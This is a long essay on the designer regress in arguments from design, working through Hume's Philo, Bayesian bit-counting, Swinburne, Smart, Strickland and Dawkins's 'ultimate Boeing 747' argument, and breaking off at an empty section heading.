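# The designer regress and the simplicity of designer hypotheses

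## What a designer costs and what it gains as an explanation

A designer hypothesis is the claim that an agent, acting for a purpose, produced some pattern in the evidence. People accept such claims every day. If twenty stones lie in a row on a beach, alternating dark and light, somebody probably laid them there. Philosophers of religion have debated this kind of inference for centuries as the teleological argument, or argument from design. William Paley, an English clergyman, gave it its best-known form in 1802, when he argued that the eye must have had a maker, just as a watch found on a heath must have had one. David Hume had already objected in 1779 that a designer's mind is orderly too, so its order also needs a cause. This objection is called the designer regress. If a designer needs explaining as much as the thing it explains, the explanation either goes back without end or stops somewhere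 arbitrary.

Much of the modern argument is about simplicity. Critics say a designer is more complicated than what it is supposed to explain, and defenders deny this. To judge between them, we need to know what "complicated" means, how much complexity should count against a hypothesis, and how much a designer would explain.

### Fit, prior probability and origin

We can ask three questions about the row of stones. The first is about fit. Would a person at work on the beach make this row more likely than the alternatives would? Second, how likely was it, before we looked at the colours, that someone had been playing with stones there? This is quite likely on a crowded holiday beach and very unlikely on an island that nobody has visited, though the row fits a stone-layer equally well in both places. Third, where did the stone-layer come from?

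In *God as the Simplest Explanation of the Universe*, the Oxford philosopher Richard Swinburne (2010) uses an example to distinguish how well a hypothesis fits the evidence from its prior probability. Three pages turn up in a library, in similar handwriting and with what looks like one connected argument. Perhaps one philosopher wrote all three, or perhaps three philosophers with similar handwriting each wrote out the same argument independently, and only page one of the first copy, page two of the second and page three of the third have survived. Either hypothesis would lead us to expect exactly these pages. Anyone would prefer the first, and the reason must be that it was more probable before we considered the pages. Swinburne holds that this prior probability depends mostly on how simple a hypothesis is, and less on its scope, meaning how much it claims about the world.

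The role of the designer's origin is less clear. A walker who infers that someone laid the stones does not first work out that person's ancestry. The designer's origin affects the comparison only if needing an explanation makes the designer less probable to begin with, and much of the disagreement among Hume's successors is about whether it does.

### The sum in bits

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, puts fit and prior probability into one sum. Write D for the designer hypothesis, R for a rival and E for the evidence. Then:

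P(D | E) / P(R | E) = [P(D) / P(R)] × [P(E | D) / P(E | R)]

On the left are the odds of D against R once the evidence is in. On the right are the odds beforehand, multiplied by the ratio of the likelihoods, where the likelihood of a hypothesis is how probable the evidence is if that hypothesis is true. Logarithms to base 2 turn the multiplication into addition:

log₂ [P(D | E) / P(R | E)] = log₂ [P(D) / P(R)] + log₂ [P(E | D) / P(E | R)]

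The unit is now the bit, one yes-or-no choice, which is worth a factor of two. Call the designer's extra cost C, the number of bits by which its prior probability falls short of the rival's. Call its gain G, the number of bits by which it fits the evidence better. The odds in the designer's favour are then

2^(G − C) to 1.

Suppose C is 20 bits and G is 30. The designer starts out about a million times less probable than its rival (2^20 is 1,048,576) but makes the evidence about a billion times more probable, so the odds end at 2^10, or 1,024 to 1, in its favour. If C is 30 and G is 20, the odds are 1,024 to 1 against it. The designer still makes the evidence about a million times more probable, which would sound overwhelming if quoted without C. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a starker example in *Bayes' rule* (2016), on the website Arbital, where a belief that starts at −30 bits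 and receives 5 bits of support ends at −25, still far less likely than the alternatives.

One answer is that C comes from the length of the hypothesis, because each extra bit needed to state it halves its prior probability. Yudkowsky argues for this penalty in *Occam's Razor*, on the website Read the Sequences. An extra bit lets a hypothesis rule out half the possibilities and so double the probability of what remains. Unless that bit at least halved the prior, we could improve a hypothesis without limit by copying the data into its statement.

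A lottery example from the philosopher Roger White, retold in *Design and life* (2025), a course handout on his work, shows why that penalty matters for designers in particular. If I win, my win gives some support to the idea that someone rigged the lottery for me, but none to the broader idea that someone rigged it. With a million tickets, a fair draw gives me a one-in-a-million chance of winning, while a draw rigged for me makes my win certain, so winning supports "rigged for me" over a fair draw by about 20 bits. But a rigger could have favoured any of a million people, so specifying me lowers the hypothesis's prior probability by about 20 bits. The two cancel, and I am left with whatever I thought about rigging before the draw. Likewise, a designer hypothesis gains no support from fitting the result if the designer's purpose was read off that result.

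So G depends on some independent idea of what the designer would want. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Arguments for God's Existence*, the philosopher of science Elliott Sober objects that one can get any likelihood from 0 to 1 for the vertebrate eye by choosing suitable assumptions about its putative designer. White thinks the objection goes too far. If ignorance of a designer's wishes blocked every inference, then, in an example from the handout, even the words "Made by God" on every hydrogen molecule would be no evidence of a designer. That seems right to me, but it answers the objection only in cases where a broad guess about agents (they write messages, they like faces) is enough to support the inference.

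### Four meanings of "simple"

The cost C depends on how simple the designer is, and the people in this debate use at least four measures.

- Few parts. The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga relies on this measure when he appeals to divine simplicity, the classical doctrine that God has no parts and no distinct attributes.
- Few entities, few properties and simple mathematical relations between them. Swinburne relies on this one, and by it a gas law that only multiplies beats a law with logarithms and square roots if both fit the measurements equally well.
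- A high chance of arising at random. The biologist Richard Dawkins, in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), relies on the reverse of this: a complex thing has parts in an arrangement that chance alone would be unlikely to produce.
- A short description. Yudkowsky relies on the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces the thing, its description length.

Any jumble is improbable in its exact details, so Dawkins also requires a complex thing to have some quality that one could specify in advance, such as the ability to fly or to stay alive. He gives the example of a bicycle lock with 4,096 positions. All are equally unlikely to turn up (12 bits each), but only 1207 opens the lock, and the manufacturer fixed that number in advance. Dawkins calls the complexity of living things "organised complexity".

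The measures can disagree about the same object. A heap of aircraft scrap may have as many parts as an airliner, but Dawkins counts the airliner as complex and the heap as simple, because almost any other arrangement of the scrap would also be a heap. Yet an exact description of the heap, down to the angle of each bolt, could easily be longer than one of the airliner, whose parts repeat and line up. Similarly, a thing with no parts and a single property, whose value is a number with a million patternless digits, is as simple as possible by a count of parts but takes millions of bits to describe.

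The measures also don't all supply a value for C. Description length gives one in bits, under the rule that each bit halves the prior. Swinburne's criteria rank hypotheses but don't quantify the difference between them. Dawkins's measure gives the probability that random assembly would produce the thing, and treating that as the prior probability that the thing exists requires a further argument.

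### Chance, bare regularity and natural process

C and G are both comparisons, so a designer has a cost or gain only relative to a specified rival. Sober's *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning* defends the general point that when hypotheses only make an observation more or less probable, the observation can favour one over another but cannot confirm or disconfirm a hypothesis considered alone.

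Chance is usually the easiest rival hypothesis to beat. White, in *Does Origins of Life Research Rest on a Mistake?* (2007), imagines three beaches. The pebbles on one are scattered in no pattern, those on another run in order of size down to the water, and those on the third form a smiling stick figure. Knab, in *Origins of Life Research Does Not Rest on a Mistake* (2016), supposes that chance makes all three arrangements equally improbable. Only the ordered pebbles and the stick figure are then evidence against chance, because only they have a rival that predicts them better. Waves that act differently on large and small pebbles would sort them by size, and an agent who bothered to move pebbles might well draw a figure. No rival makes that particular scatter more likely than chance does.

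Dawkins also uses the example of a beach, where a tribe attributes the sorted pebbles to a Great Spirit with a tidy mind. The tribe is right that the pattern is not due to chance, and a tidy spirit would explain it much better than chance does. But the waves are a better explanation than the spirit, because they predict the sorting at least as well and everyone on the shore already believes they exist.

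A designer hypothesis can also lose when nobody knows of any such process. Its rival is then a bare regularity, a pattern accepted as a fact about the data with no agent behind it. The twenty stones can illustrate this if we give the hypotheses some invented numbers. Under the chance hypothesis, each stone is equally likely to be dark or light. Under the designer hypothesis, someone lays one of sixteen neat patterns, all equally likely.

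| Hypothesis | Extra cost over chance | Probability of the row | Gain over chance | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0 bits | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Someone laid a neat pattern | 10 bits | 1 in 16 | 16 bits | 6 bits |
| The colours alternate, dark first | 8 bits | 1 | 20 bits | 12 bits |

The designer hypothesis beats chance by 64 to 1 but loses to the bare regularity by the same margin. Specifying a person who wanted exactly this row does not help, because it improves the fit by four bits but adds four bits to the complexity penalty. On a real beach the result goes the other way, because people lay stones in patterns and stones left to themselves do not alternate. If the regularity's penalty is raised to 30 bits to reflect that, the designer hypothesis wins by 65,536 to 1 on the same row of stones.

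White thinks we must know quite a lot about a natural process before it counts as a rival explanation, at least for the origin of life. He argues that blind laws are no more biased toward valuable outcomes than blind chance is, so unless we suspect that life arose on purpose, we should be content to call it a lucky accident. Knab answers with a coin that formed in a fissure deep in the earth and could have any bias, each as likely as the next. We have no reason to expect this coin to favour heads, yet it gives two heads in a row a probability of 1/3, where a fair coin gives 1/4. For ten heads the probabilities are 1/11 and 1/1,024, so the unknown process makes the result about 93 times more probable. A single head, though, has probability 1/2 on either coin, and White could reply that the one origin of life we know of is like a single head. Knab grants that this reply is open to White but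 says he has to argue for it. I conclude only that an unexplained process can fit the data better than chance does before anyone can say how it works, if the data contain enough repetition.

A designer hypothesis also competes with explanations that nobody has thought of yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that no one can estimate the likelihood of a hypothesis without knowing its details. It adds that, on some views, this undid the older design arguments, which were the most reasonable available until Darwin supplied an alternative whose likelihood no one could have anticipated.

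Finding a natural process does not always rule out a designer, either. In the encyclopedia's example, relatives suspect a niece of poisoning her rich uncle. The investigation finds that he mixed up his medicines, and the relatives reply that she must have switched the bottles. They may be right, but the mix-up now explains the death, so the niece's involvement has to make the mix-up itself probable enough to justify the added complexity.

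### Eight cases, from Hume to a language model

Four of the cases where people have debated this cost, or where one can count it, concern God. Hume asked what causes the order in the designer's ideas. Dawkins called God the ultimate Boeing 747, meaning something at least as improbable as anything God might explain. Plantinga replied that intelligent beings could still explain tractors found on another planet, and that a being that could not have failed to exist is not improbable. Swinburne holds that God is the simplest kind of person there could be.

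Two more cases measure simplicity by program length. Yudkowsky compares Thor with Maxwell's equations, the laws of electricity and magnetism, and asks which needs the longer program. The other case starts from the universal prior, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised and which weights each program by one half to the power of its length in bits. Some short programs might simulate universes containing civilisations whose members have their own purposes, and a prior meant to favour simplicity would then give weight to designers.

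The last two cases concern a learner, a system that adjusts itself to predict or to score well on the data it receives. One learner has never met people, and the other is a language model that has read about its makers. Each could in principle arrive at the trainer hypothesis, that an agent chose its tasks, data or rewards for a purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, design inferences cause little controversy when the agent is a natural one, human or alien, and a trainer is a person or a company. Unlike in the Thor case, we also know that the trainer exists, so we can use the learner to test whether a true designer hypothesis may still add more complexity than its predictions justify. As in the beach case, the rewards might follow a bare regularity that predicts them just as well without an agent. How much complexity the trainer hypothesis adds depends on what the learner already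 represents. A system with no data about people would have to build the idea of an agent from nothing, while a language model already has that idea and needs only the extra bits that connect it to its own training.

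## Hume's question of what causes the designer's ideas

Three characters argue about God in Hume's *Dialogues concerning Natural Religion* (1779). Cleanthes defends the argument from design. The world resembles a machine, he says, and people make machines, so the author of nature must be something like a human mind, though far greater. Demea is an orthodox believer who thinks God's nature lies beyond human understanding. Philo is a sceptic, and many readers take him for Hume's spokesman. In Part IV of the book, Philo asks what would have put the ideas in the designer's mind into order. (Scholars number the paragraphs, so 4.7 is the seventh paragraph of Part IV.)

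### Does a simple mind count as a mind?

Philo's question does not apply to a designer whose mind contains nothing to put in order, and Demea believes in such a God. In 4.2 Demea describes the human soul as a composition of faculties, passions and ideas, whose arrangement keeps changing as a person reasons. He cannot see how anything like that could be simple and unchanging, as theists hold God to be. They believe that God sees past, present and future in one act, and that his love and hatred are a single operation.

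Cleanthes replies in 4.3 that a mind whose thoughts are not distinct and successive has no reason, will or love, and so is not a mind. He adds that anyone who believes in such a being is an atheist without knowing it. Philo remarks in 4.4 that this makes almost all the orthodox theologians atheists. But Cleanthes' reply commits him to a designer with many distinct ideas. In 4.5 Philo accepts this for the sake of argument and says that such a God would plan the world as an architect plans a house, by arranging ideas in his head.

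Cleanthes's argument needs God to have distinct ideas. An architect's plan is our reason for expecting one house rather than another. If nothing in God's mind distinguishes a plan for this world from a plan for some other world, it is hard to see why positing a designer should make this world any more likely. Demea's God avoids Philo's question by having no distinct ideas, but the designer hypothesis may then lose its advantage in predicting this world. Later appeals to divine simplicity run the same risk.

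### A world of ideas and a world of objects

Philo says in 4.6 that he cannot see what Cleanthes gains by supposing a plan in God's mind, whether we judge by reason or by experience. He starts with reason, arguing in 4.7 that if we can learn anything about causes by abstract reason, we can learn that "a mental world, or universe of ideas, requires a cause as much" as a material one does. If the two worlds have a similar arrangement, they require similar causes.

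In 4.8 Philo turns to experience, which gives us small samples of both a mental world and a material one: our own minds, and the bodies of plants and animals. Thought depends on many things, including age, health, weather, food, company and books, and no two people think exactly alike. As far as anyone can judge, the causes of thought are at least as numerous and delicate as those of a living body. Cleanthes could fairly object that these samples come from minds with bodies, and that God's mind need not change with the weather. But his own argument starts from human minds, so the less God's mind resembles ours in what it depends on, the weaker the likeness that led him to infer a mind.

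Philo then sets out the regress in 4.9. If the order of the material world leads us to a world of ideas in God's mind, we have the same reason to trace that world of ideas to another one, and so on. He recalls the story of the Indian philosopher and his elephant. In John Locke's version, the philosopher says that the earth rests on an elephant and the elephant on a tortoise, but when asked what the tortoise rests on, he can only say something, he knows not what. Philo asks, "But if we stop, and go no farther; why go so far?" He suggests that we might as well stop at the material world and suppose that it contains the principle of its own order.

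Commentators disagree about what Philo is recommending here. *An 'Inconvenience' of Anthropomorphism*, an essay on this part of the *Dialogues*, contrasts two readings. George Nathan thinks Philo gives up only the idea that the cause of order lies outside the world, and still allows that the cause is intelligent, something like a mind within nature. Nelson Pike thinks Philo would treat the order of the material world as an ultimate fact that needs no explanation. Cleanthes's external architect seems unnecessary on both readings.

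Philo then considers whether the series might end with God's ideas, if they fall into order by their own nature. He replies in 4.10 that if this means anything, it makes just as much sense to say that the parts of the material world fall into order by their own nature. In 4.11 he adds that we have some experience of ideas falling into order without any known cause, but much more experience of matter doing so, whenever an animal develops or a plant grows. We have also seen disordered thought in madness and disordered matter in decay. So nothing in our experience suggests that order belongs to thought more than to matter.

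In 4.12, Philo compares the claim that God's ideas are in order because God has a rational faculty to the explanations of the Peripatetics, the followers of Aristotle. They said that bread nourishes by its nutritive faculty and that senna, a laxative, purges by its purgative faculty. Philo thinks such answers only disguise ignorance of the cause, and one could equally say that material objects have a faculty of order and proportion.

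### The threat of a regress and the parity claim

These paragraphs contain two arguments that are easily confused. The first assumes that everything orderly has an orderly cause, so a designer requires another designer, and the series never ends. Anyone who rejects that assumption can avoid the regress by stopping at God. The second argument is that stopping at a mind is no better than stopping at matter.

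The parity claim doesn't need the premise. Philo argues for parity most directly in 4.10 to 4.12, after allowing, for the sake of argument, that God's ideas might order themselves. The series then stops after one step, but he still complains that the step achieved nothing. *Hume's criticism of the design argument*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame, treats this as the core of the objection: the designer would need explaining as much as the world does, so appealing to one doesn't really explain any more.

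Some invented numbers show how the parity claim works without a regress. Suppose the hypothesis that the world's order is a bare regularity has a complexity penalty of 100 bits. If Philo is right, a mind that contains a plan with the same order also has a penalty of 100 bits, and adding that this mind carries out its plans may take 5 more. Both hypotheses predict the world equally well, so the extra 5 bits make the odds 32 to 1 against the designer. If the penalty for a mind with such a plan were only 60 bits, the designer hypothesis would instead be ahead by 35 bits, or more than 30 billion to 1. Neither calculation requires an explanation of where the mind came from.

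Hume did not measure order in bits, and his claim is about explanation. Turning it into a claim about probability requires the further assumption that unexplained order counts against a hypothesis in proportion to how much of it there is. With that assumption, the dispute is over whether the penalty for positing the designer's mind is closer to 60 bits or 100. Philo supports 100 by arguing that the plan has the same arrangement as the world, and Cleanthes never argues for a lower number.

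### Cleanthes's reply, tested on a gas

Cleanthes replies in 4.13 that Philo's demand is absurd. He argues that even in common life we can give the cause of an event without knowing the cause of that cause. Philosophers admit that ultimate causes are unknown, and the principles they use to explain phenomena are as mysterious to them as the phenomena are to everybody else. He says, "I have found a Deity; and here I stop my enquiry."

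Philo answers in 4.14 that naturalists do explain particular effects by more general causes, which may themselves remain inexplicable. But they never thought it satisfactory to explain a particular effect by a particular cause that was "no more to be accounted for than the effect itself".

Swinburne rejected this answer early in his career, in *The Argument from Design* (1968). He says that Y can explain X even if nothing explains Y, and Hume himself has Cleanthes give this reply. He adds that scientists have always been willing to postulate things merely to explain effects, provided those things account for the effects simply and coherently. His example is molecules, which explained a great many phenomena even though nobody could account for molecules any better than for those phenomena.

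We can work through part of that example. Put N molecules, each of mass m, in a cubical box with sides of length L. A molecule that moves at speed u straight towards one wall bounces back, which changes its momentum by 2mu, and it returns to hit the same wall after 2L/u seconds. Its average force on the wall is therefore mu²/L, and dividing by the wall's area gives a pressure of mu²/L³. Adding up all N molecules, and writing V for the volume of the box, we get

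pressure × V = N × m × (the average of u²),

where u is now each molecule's speed in the direction of that wall. If the speeds stay the same, squeezing the gas into half the volume doubles its pressure. This is Boyle's law, which people had known from experiment for a long time before they could derive it in this way.

The derivation doesn't explain why there are molecules, but it is still a good explanation. So Cleanthes is right that a cause can be worth accepting before anyone has explained it, and the threat of a regress fails as a general objection.

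Swinburne's molecules, however, are the kind of general cause that Philo allows. A single molecule has no pressure, and the same few assumptions cover every box of gas. A different hypothesis would be that each flask contains a spirit that presses on the glass with a strength equal to whatever pressure we measure. This also explains the pressure by something unexplained, but it needs a new strength for every flask, so it assumes as much as it explains. Philo thinks that a divine plan with the same arrangement as the world is a cause like the spirit, and the example of molecules does not show otherwise.

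Philo's wording may be a little too strict. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by the pull of a single unseen planet. The planet was a particular cause, and no one could say why it was there. But its mass and a few numbers describing its orbit accounted for decades of observations, and an observatory in Berlin found Neptune within about a degree of the predicted place. A better version of Philo's rule would be that an unexplained cause has to account for more than we must assume to state it.

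Swinburne also gives an example of an analogy that failed. Nineteenth-century physicists supposed that light travels as a wave through an elastic solid, the aether. Light turned out to behave differently from waves in ordinary solids, so they had to give the aether one peculiar property after another, until they concluded that the argument for its existence was very weak. Swinburne accepts that the argument for a designer can weaken in the same way. Human agents have bodies and limited power, while an agent responsible for the laws of nature would have no body and no such limits on its power, and each difference weakens the analogy.

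### Swinburne's appeal to the laws of nature

Swinburne's 1968 paper also changes what the designer is supposed to explain. He distinguishes two kinds of order. A *regularity of copresence* is a pattern in space at one time, such as books in alphabetical order on a shelf. A *regularity of succession* is a pattern in how things behave over time, such as bodies attracting one another according to Newton's law of gravitation. Eighteenth-century writers mostly marvelled at regularities of copresence in eyes, bones and muscles, and Darwin then explained how natural processes could produce them. Swinburne prefers to argue from regularities of succession, the laws of nature. Science explains a law by deriving it from a more general law, so it cannot explain the most general laws.

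Swinburne knows of one kind of explanation other than laws, the free choice of a rational agent. People produce regularities of succession when they sing or dance, and he suggests that an agent might produce the regular motions of nature in a similar way. He takes this suggestion seriously because it would make explanation simpler. We already explain some events by laws and others by people's choices. If the laws are the work of an agent, the two kinds of explanation reduce to one.

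This change of subject deals with one of Philo's best examples, the growing plant, in which matter seems to put itself in order. Swinburne points out that the seed produces the plant only because the laws of biochemistry continue to hold, so growth is not an example of a law arising by itself. Philo could reply that no one has seen a mind produce a fundamental law either. A singer relies on the laws of acoustics and physiology, just as the seed relies on those of biochemistry.

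In the paper, only the reduction from two kinds of explanation to one might make a mind a better stopping place than matter, and this reduction depends on human choices being a separate kind of cause. Swinburne says he assumes this in the absence of a good argument that people are like machines. If brain processes governed by ordinary laws produce our choices, we already have only one kind of explanation, and a bodiless agent would add a second. Olding's reply, also called *The Argument from Design* (1971), attacks these dualist assumptions and argues that they make the whole argument less plausible. J. C. A. Gaskin's *The Design Argument* defends Hume more broadly, holding that most of his criticisms are much more powerful than Swinburne allowed.

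Swinburne claims only that the argument commits no formal fallacy. He says that its success depends entirely on the strength of the analogy between human products and natural laws, which he declines to assess.

### Smart's blueprint

Recent critics usually put Hume's question in terms of complexity. The philosopher Lloyd Strickland, in *The "who designed the designer?" objection to design arguments*, distinguishes two versions. In the first, the designer is complex. Colin McGinn, for instance, calls God the supreme example of a complex being, who would need a super-God to design him, and that super-God would need a super-super-God, and so on. Strickland thinks this version, which is also Dawkins's, uses "complex" in two different senses. In the second, the designer may be simple but its ideas are complex, which is closer to what Philo said.

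The second version also avoids a common defence. The Christian philosopher William Lane Craig says that critics confuse a mind, which is immaterial and has no parts, with its thoughts, which may be complex. Strickland observes that this defence practically invites the second version, since the complexity of the thoughts would still need explaining. He adds that an idea does not take on the properties of its object, so the idea of a green rectangle is neither green nor rectangular. The content of an idea, such as the plan for a universe, may still be complex.

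The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart made the best-known case that the plan must be complex. If an engineer draws a blueprint for an apparatus, Smart argues in *Atheism and Theism* (2003), the blueprint will contain any complexity in the apparatus that wasn't already in the components. He doesn't claim that God would have to plan every leaf, because simple rules applied repeatedly can generate very complex patterns. His example is the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate shape produced by repeating one short formula. Even complex animals can come from a simple recipe, in which a star like the sun shines on a planet like the earth for hundreds of millions of years and, with luck, something like elephants or mermaids evolves.

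But whoever uses that recipe relies on laws of nature that already hold. A designer of the universe has to settle both the laws and the initial conditions, and Smart says that its mind must contain a structure at least as complex as these. So the hypothesis includes everything the atheist has to accept, plus at least as much complexity again in the designer's mind. By Ockham's razor, the principle that we should not multiply entities needlessly, we should leave the designer out. If someone replied that God's mind just is the structure of the laws and initial conditions, Smart would say that this belief no longer differed from atheism.

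Smart allows that a designer's value as an explanation could outweigh its extravagance in one case, which physicists call fine-tuning. The constants of physics seem to have values that permit life, and slightly different values would have ruled it out. Smart also considers rival explanations, including a huge collection of universes whose constants vary at random and a deeper physical theory that nobody has found.

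### Collins, Richmond and Barr on the contents of God's mind

The American philosopher Robin Collins defends the argument from fine-tuning. One of his replies to Smart, in *The Fine-Tuning Design Argument* (Collins 1999), is that the objection works only against people who claim that all organised complexity needs an explanation. His own argument requires only that fine-tuning be more probable if God exists than if there is a single universe with no God. If explorers on Mars found a sealed dome with breathable air, a comfortable temperature and a system for producing food, they would infer that intelligent beings had been there, even though such beings would probably be much more complex than the dome.

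This argument is right that the dome would be far more likely if Martians existed, however complex they were. But the case for a designer also depends on how probable the designer was before we saw the evidence. Martians do unusually well on this count, because we know that natural processes have produced intelligent life on at least one planet. We have no comparable reason to expect a mind that precedes all natural processes.

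Collins is also less willing to accept an atheist's explanation that itself needs explaining. In the same chapter he considers the idea that a mechanism generates many universes, a few of which happen to permit life. He objects that the generator would need well-adjusted laws of its own, which seems to move the problem of design "up one level". A 2008 post on the blog exapologist, *curious move in robin collins defense*, describes the same pair of claims in a later chapter by Collins, that an unexplained complex thing may explain fine-tuning if it is God, but that a universe generator would itself require a designer. Collins could defend this difference, and answer the parity claim directly, by showing that God needs less unexplained complexity than a generator does. He says in 1999 that he has an argument for this elsewhere.

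Strickland reports a 2005 argument by Collins that partly addresses Hume's question. Collins argues that a blueprint for a world is just a possible world, and that God, being omniscient, thinks of all possible worlds. Possible worlds are complex, but on his view theists and atheists alike regard their existence as self-explanatory. Patrick Richmond similarly argues that God's mind contains every possible idea, so it needs no special explanation that this particular plan is among them.

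This argument has some merit, because a complete collection can be simpler than one of its members. A short program can print every possible string of 100 zeros and ones, but specifying one patternless string takes about 100 bits. But God is supposed to have made this world, not every possible world. If a designer starts with every plan in mind, the complexity moves from having the plan to choosing it. Collins and Richmond would need a purpose that can be stated briefly and narrows the choice, such as a wish for a world with conscious creatures, and a reason to expect that purpose other than the existence of conscious creatures.

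Stephen Barr denies that the plan is complex. He thinks of God as a single infinite thought, and says that understanding holds many things together in one insight, so a more powerful insight unifies and simplifies more. Newton's theory of gravity, for example, brought falling apples and orbiting planets under one law. But someone who thinks there is no mind behind that law can accept it too. If a perfect understanding of the world would be simple, then the world has a simple description, which also makes it easier to accept the world as a bare regularity.

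Strickland objects that all three replies borrow attributes from the God of classical theism. A design argument, if it works, shows that there is a designer of some sort, but not that this designer is omniscient or omnipotent, so defenders of the argument cannot use those attributes to protect it. The objection has less force against someone who believes in such a God for other reasons and wants to know only whether the belief is consistent.

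### Designing without a blueprint

Strickland prefers to attack Smart's assumptions. He says that not every designer follows a mental blueprint. A spider spins its web by instinct, and children build things in play without planning them. He also mentions the Hindu notion of *lila*, that the world is the spontaneous product of God's creative play.

The spider is an awkward example because, although it has no drawing of the web in its head, it has an inherited nervous system that natural selection has shaped to produce webs, and that system needs explaining at least as much as a drawing would. Play avoids this problem but creates another. If a child at play was equally likely to build any of a million things, the hypothesis that a child was playing gives the thing actually built a probability of one in a million. Likewise, a playful designer needs no detailed plan, but without one we have little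 reason to expect a world like ours.

Strickland's second point is that the laws and initial conditions might themselves come from a much simpler algorithm. He cites rule 30, which the physicist Stephen Wolfram studied. It starts with a row of cells that are all white except for one black cell, and adds new rows underneath. The color of each new cell depends on the three cells directly above, above left and above right. The new cell is black if the above-left cell is black and the other two are white, or if the above-left cell is white and at least one of the other two is black. Writing 1 for black and 0 for white, and leaving out the white cells on either side, the first four rows are 1, 111, 11001 and 1101111. The pattern soon becomes irregular and intricate. There are only 256 rules of this type, so eight bits are enough to specify this one.

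Smart had already granted that simple rules can have complex results. Strickland applies the point one step further back, to the laws themselves, and he is right that the designer's plan could then be much simpler than Smart assumed. But an atheist can use the same algorithm. If eight bits in a designer's mind are enough to produce the laws of nature, then eight bits are enough without the designer, and Smart can still complain that the designer hypothesis contains the same thing twice. The rule 30 reply makes both sides' assumptions smaller without making the designer hypothesis simpler than its rival.

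His third point is that nobody assumes another architect put the plan of a building into an architect's mind, so we need not assume that a further designer put a plan into the mind of a cosmic designer. This seems to me to refute any argument that every complex plan requires its own planner, but it does not affect Philo's parity claim. We don't look for a second architect because we know roughly where architects' plans come from, including training, other buildings and the client's needs. Philo makes the same observation about thought in general in 4.8, where he lists company and books among the things that affect it.

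### Absolute and comparative shortcomings

Many defenders of design, including Craig, think Cleanthes's reply settles the question. Craig says that if every explanation had to be explained, we would face an infinite regress and could explain nothing. Strickland first objects that a demand for further explanations need not lead to a regress, since the chain might end in a brute fact. Bertrand Russell thought it ended with the universe: "I should say that the universe is just there, and that's all."

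Strickland mainly criticizes Craig for overlooking the distinction between absolute and comparative shortcomings. An absolute shortcoming counts against a hypothesis whatever the alternatives are, while a comparative one counts against it only because some plausible rival does better on that point. Strickland agrees with Cleanthes that an unexplained designer is not an absolute shortcoming, and says that even an endless series of designers would not disprove design. But either may be a comparative shortcoming if a rival such as Russell's naturalism avoids the problem. Cleanthes's reply is therefore not enough to defend design.

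The distinction is useful, but Russell's view is a less clear example than Strickland suggests. Russell avoids an unexplained designer by accepting an unexplained universe, so both sides end with something they cannot explain. They have to be compared on how much each explains and how much each leaves unexplained. Smart was willing to accept that test. In a 1985 passage that Collins quotes, he says that if adding God really makes our whole picture of the world simpler, "then the atheist should be a theist."

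## Dawkins's ultimate Boeing 747 argument

In Part IV of the *Dialogues*, Philo argues that a designer's mind would need explaining as much as the world does. Dawkins goes further than Philo in chapter 4 of *The God Delusion* (2006), arguing that such a mind is unlikely to exist. He calls his argument the Ultimate Boeing 747 Gambit.

### Hoyle's junkyard

The name refers to a remark attributed to the astronomer Fred Hoyle, that life was about as likely to begin on Earth by chance as a tornado in a junkyard was to assemble a Boeing 747. *Atheistic Teleological Arguments, Part 6*, a Secular Frontier blog post on Dawkins's chapter, writes the chance of assembling the aircraft as x/y, where y is the number of ways to combine the parts and x is the number that produce a working aircraft. Creationists have since used the comparison to argue that organs, living creatures and the universe did not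 arise by chance.

Dawkins agrees that chance could not assemble an eye in one go, but natural selection keeps each small improvement and builds on it. In *The God Delusion*, he compares this to a badly designed combination lock on a bank vault, which lets out a little money as each dial approaches its correct setting. If the lock has four dials with eight digits each, a burglar without hints may have to try all 4,096 combinations, but one who can tell when each dial is right needs at most 32 tries.

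Dawkins then applies Hoyle's comparison to the designer. In a passage that Secular Frontier quotes, he says that however improbable the thing we want to explain, "the designer himself has got to be at least as improbable." Natural selection can answer Hoyle's objection about the eye, but believers don't think that any such process produced God. In *Excerpts from Alvin Plantinga's review of The God Delusion*, Plantinga (2007) summarizes Dawkins's reasoning that a God would need to be hugely complex, and that greater complexity means lower probability.

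### The argument in steps

Dawkins wrote for a general audience and did not number his premises. His argument might run like this:

1. Anyone who designed the complex things in the world must be at least as complex as they are.
2. A complex thing is very improbable unless a gradual process built it up from simpler things.
3. No gradual process built up God.
4. So it is very improbable that there is a God who designed the complex things in the world.

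The philosopher Erik Wielenberg (2009), in *Dawkins's Gambit, Hume's Aroma, and God's Simplicity*, gives a five-step version of the argument. As in the list above, he has Dawkins claim that a designer must be at least as complex as what it designs. But he refers to an external explanation instead of a gradual process, so that anything that complex is very improbable if nothing outside it explains it.

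The difference matters for a designer made by another designer. Such a designer has an external explanation, so Wielenberg's premise does not count against it, even if the series of designers goes back forever. Dawkins is stricter. In *Why There Almost Certainly Is No God*, Dawkins (2006) mentions Francis Crick and Leslie Orgel's playful suggestion that aliens seeded the earth with bacteria from a rocket, and says that the aliens must ultimately have evolved from simpler beginnings. In a passage of *The God Delusion* that appears on the web page *Human Potential*, he even allows for a superhuman designer of our universe, provided that it came from "some kind of cumulative escalator or crane" ("crane" is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for any process that builds complexity gradually). The four-step version is closer to these passages, but Wielenberg's makes it easier to see the claim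 many believers would deny, that lacking an outside cause makes God improbable.

Other reconstructions are mostly about explanation. The blog Vukutu quotes one by the philosopher Gary Gutting. In it, a designer cannot explain the universe's complexity because the designer would be even more complex and would itself need explaining. The reconstruction adds the premise that natural selection can explain apparent design, and concludes that God almost certainly does not exist. Gutting objects to the last step with good reason, because something can exist even if it is a poor explanation, as Jupiter is of the tides.

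In *Is the God Hypothesis improbable?*, the philosopher Logan Paul Gage tries to fill the gap in Dawkins's argument with two more premises: that natural explanations of apparent design are possible, and that nobody has a plausible argument for God other than the argument from design. With these premises, if God is also a bad explanation of apparent design, belief in God has no support left. Gage doubts both premises, and remarks that Dawkins takes only 33 pages to reject the traditional arguments for God.

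### From explanation to probability

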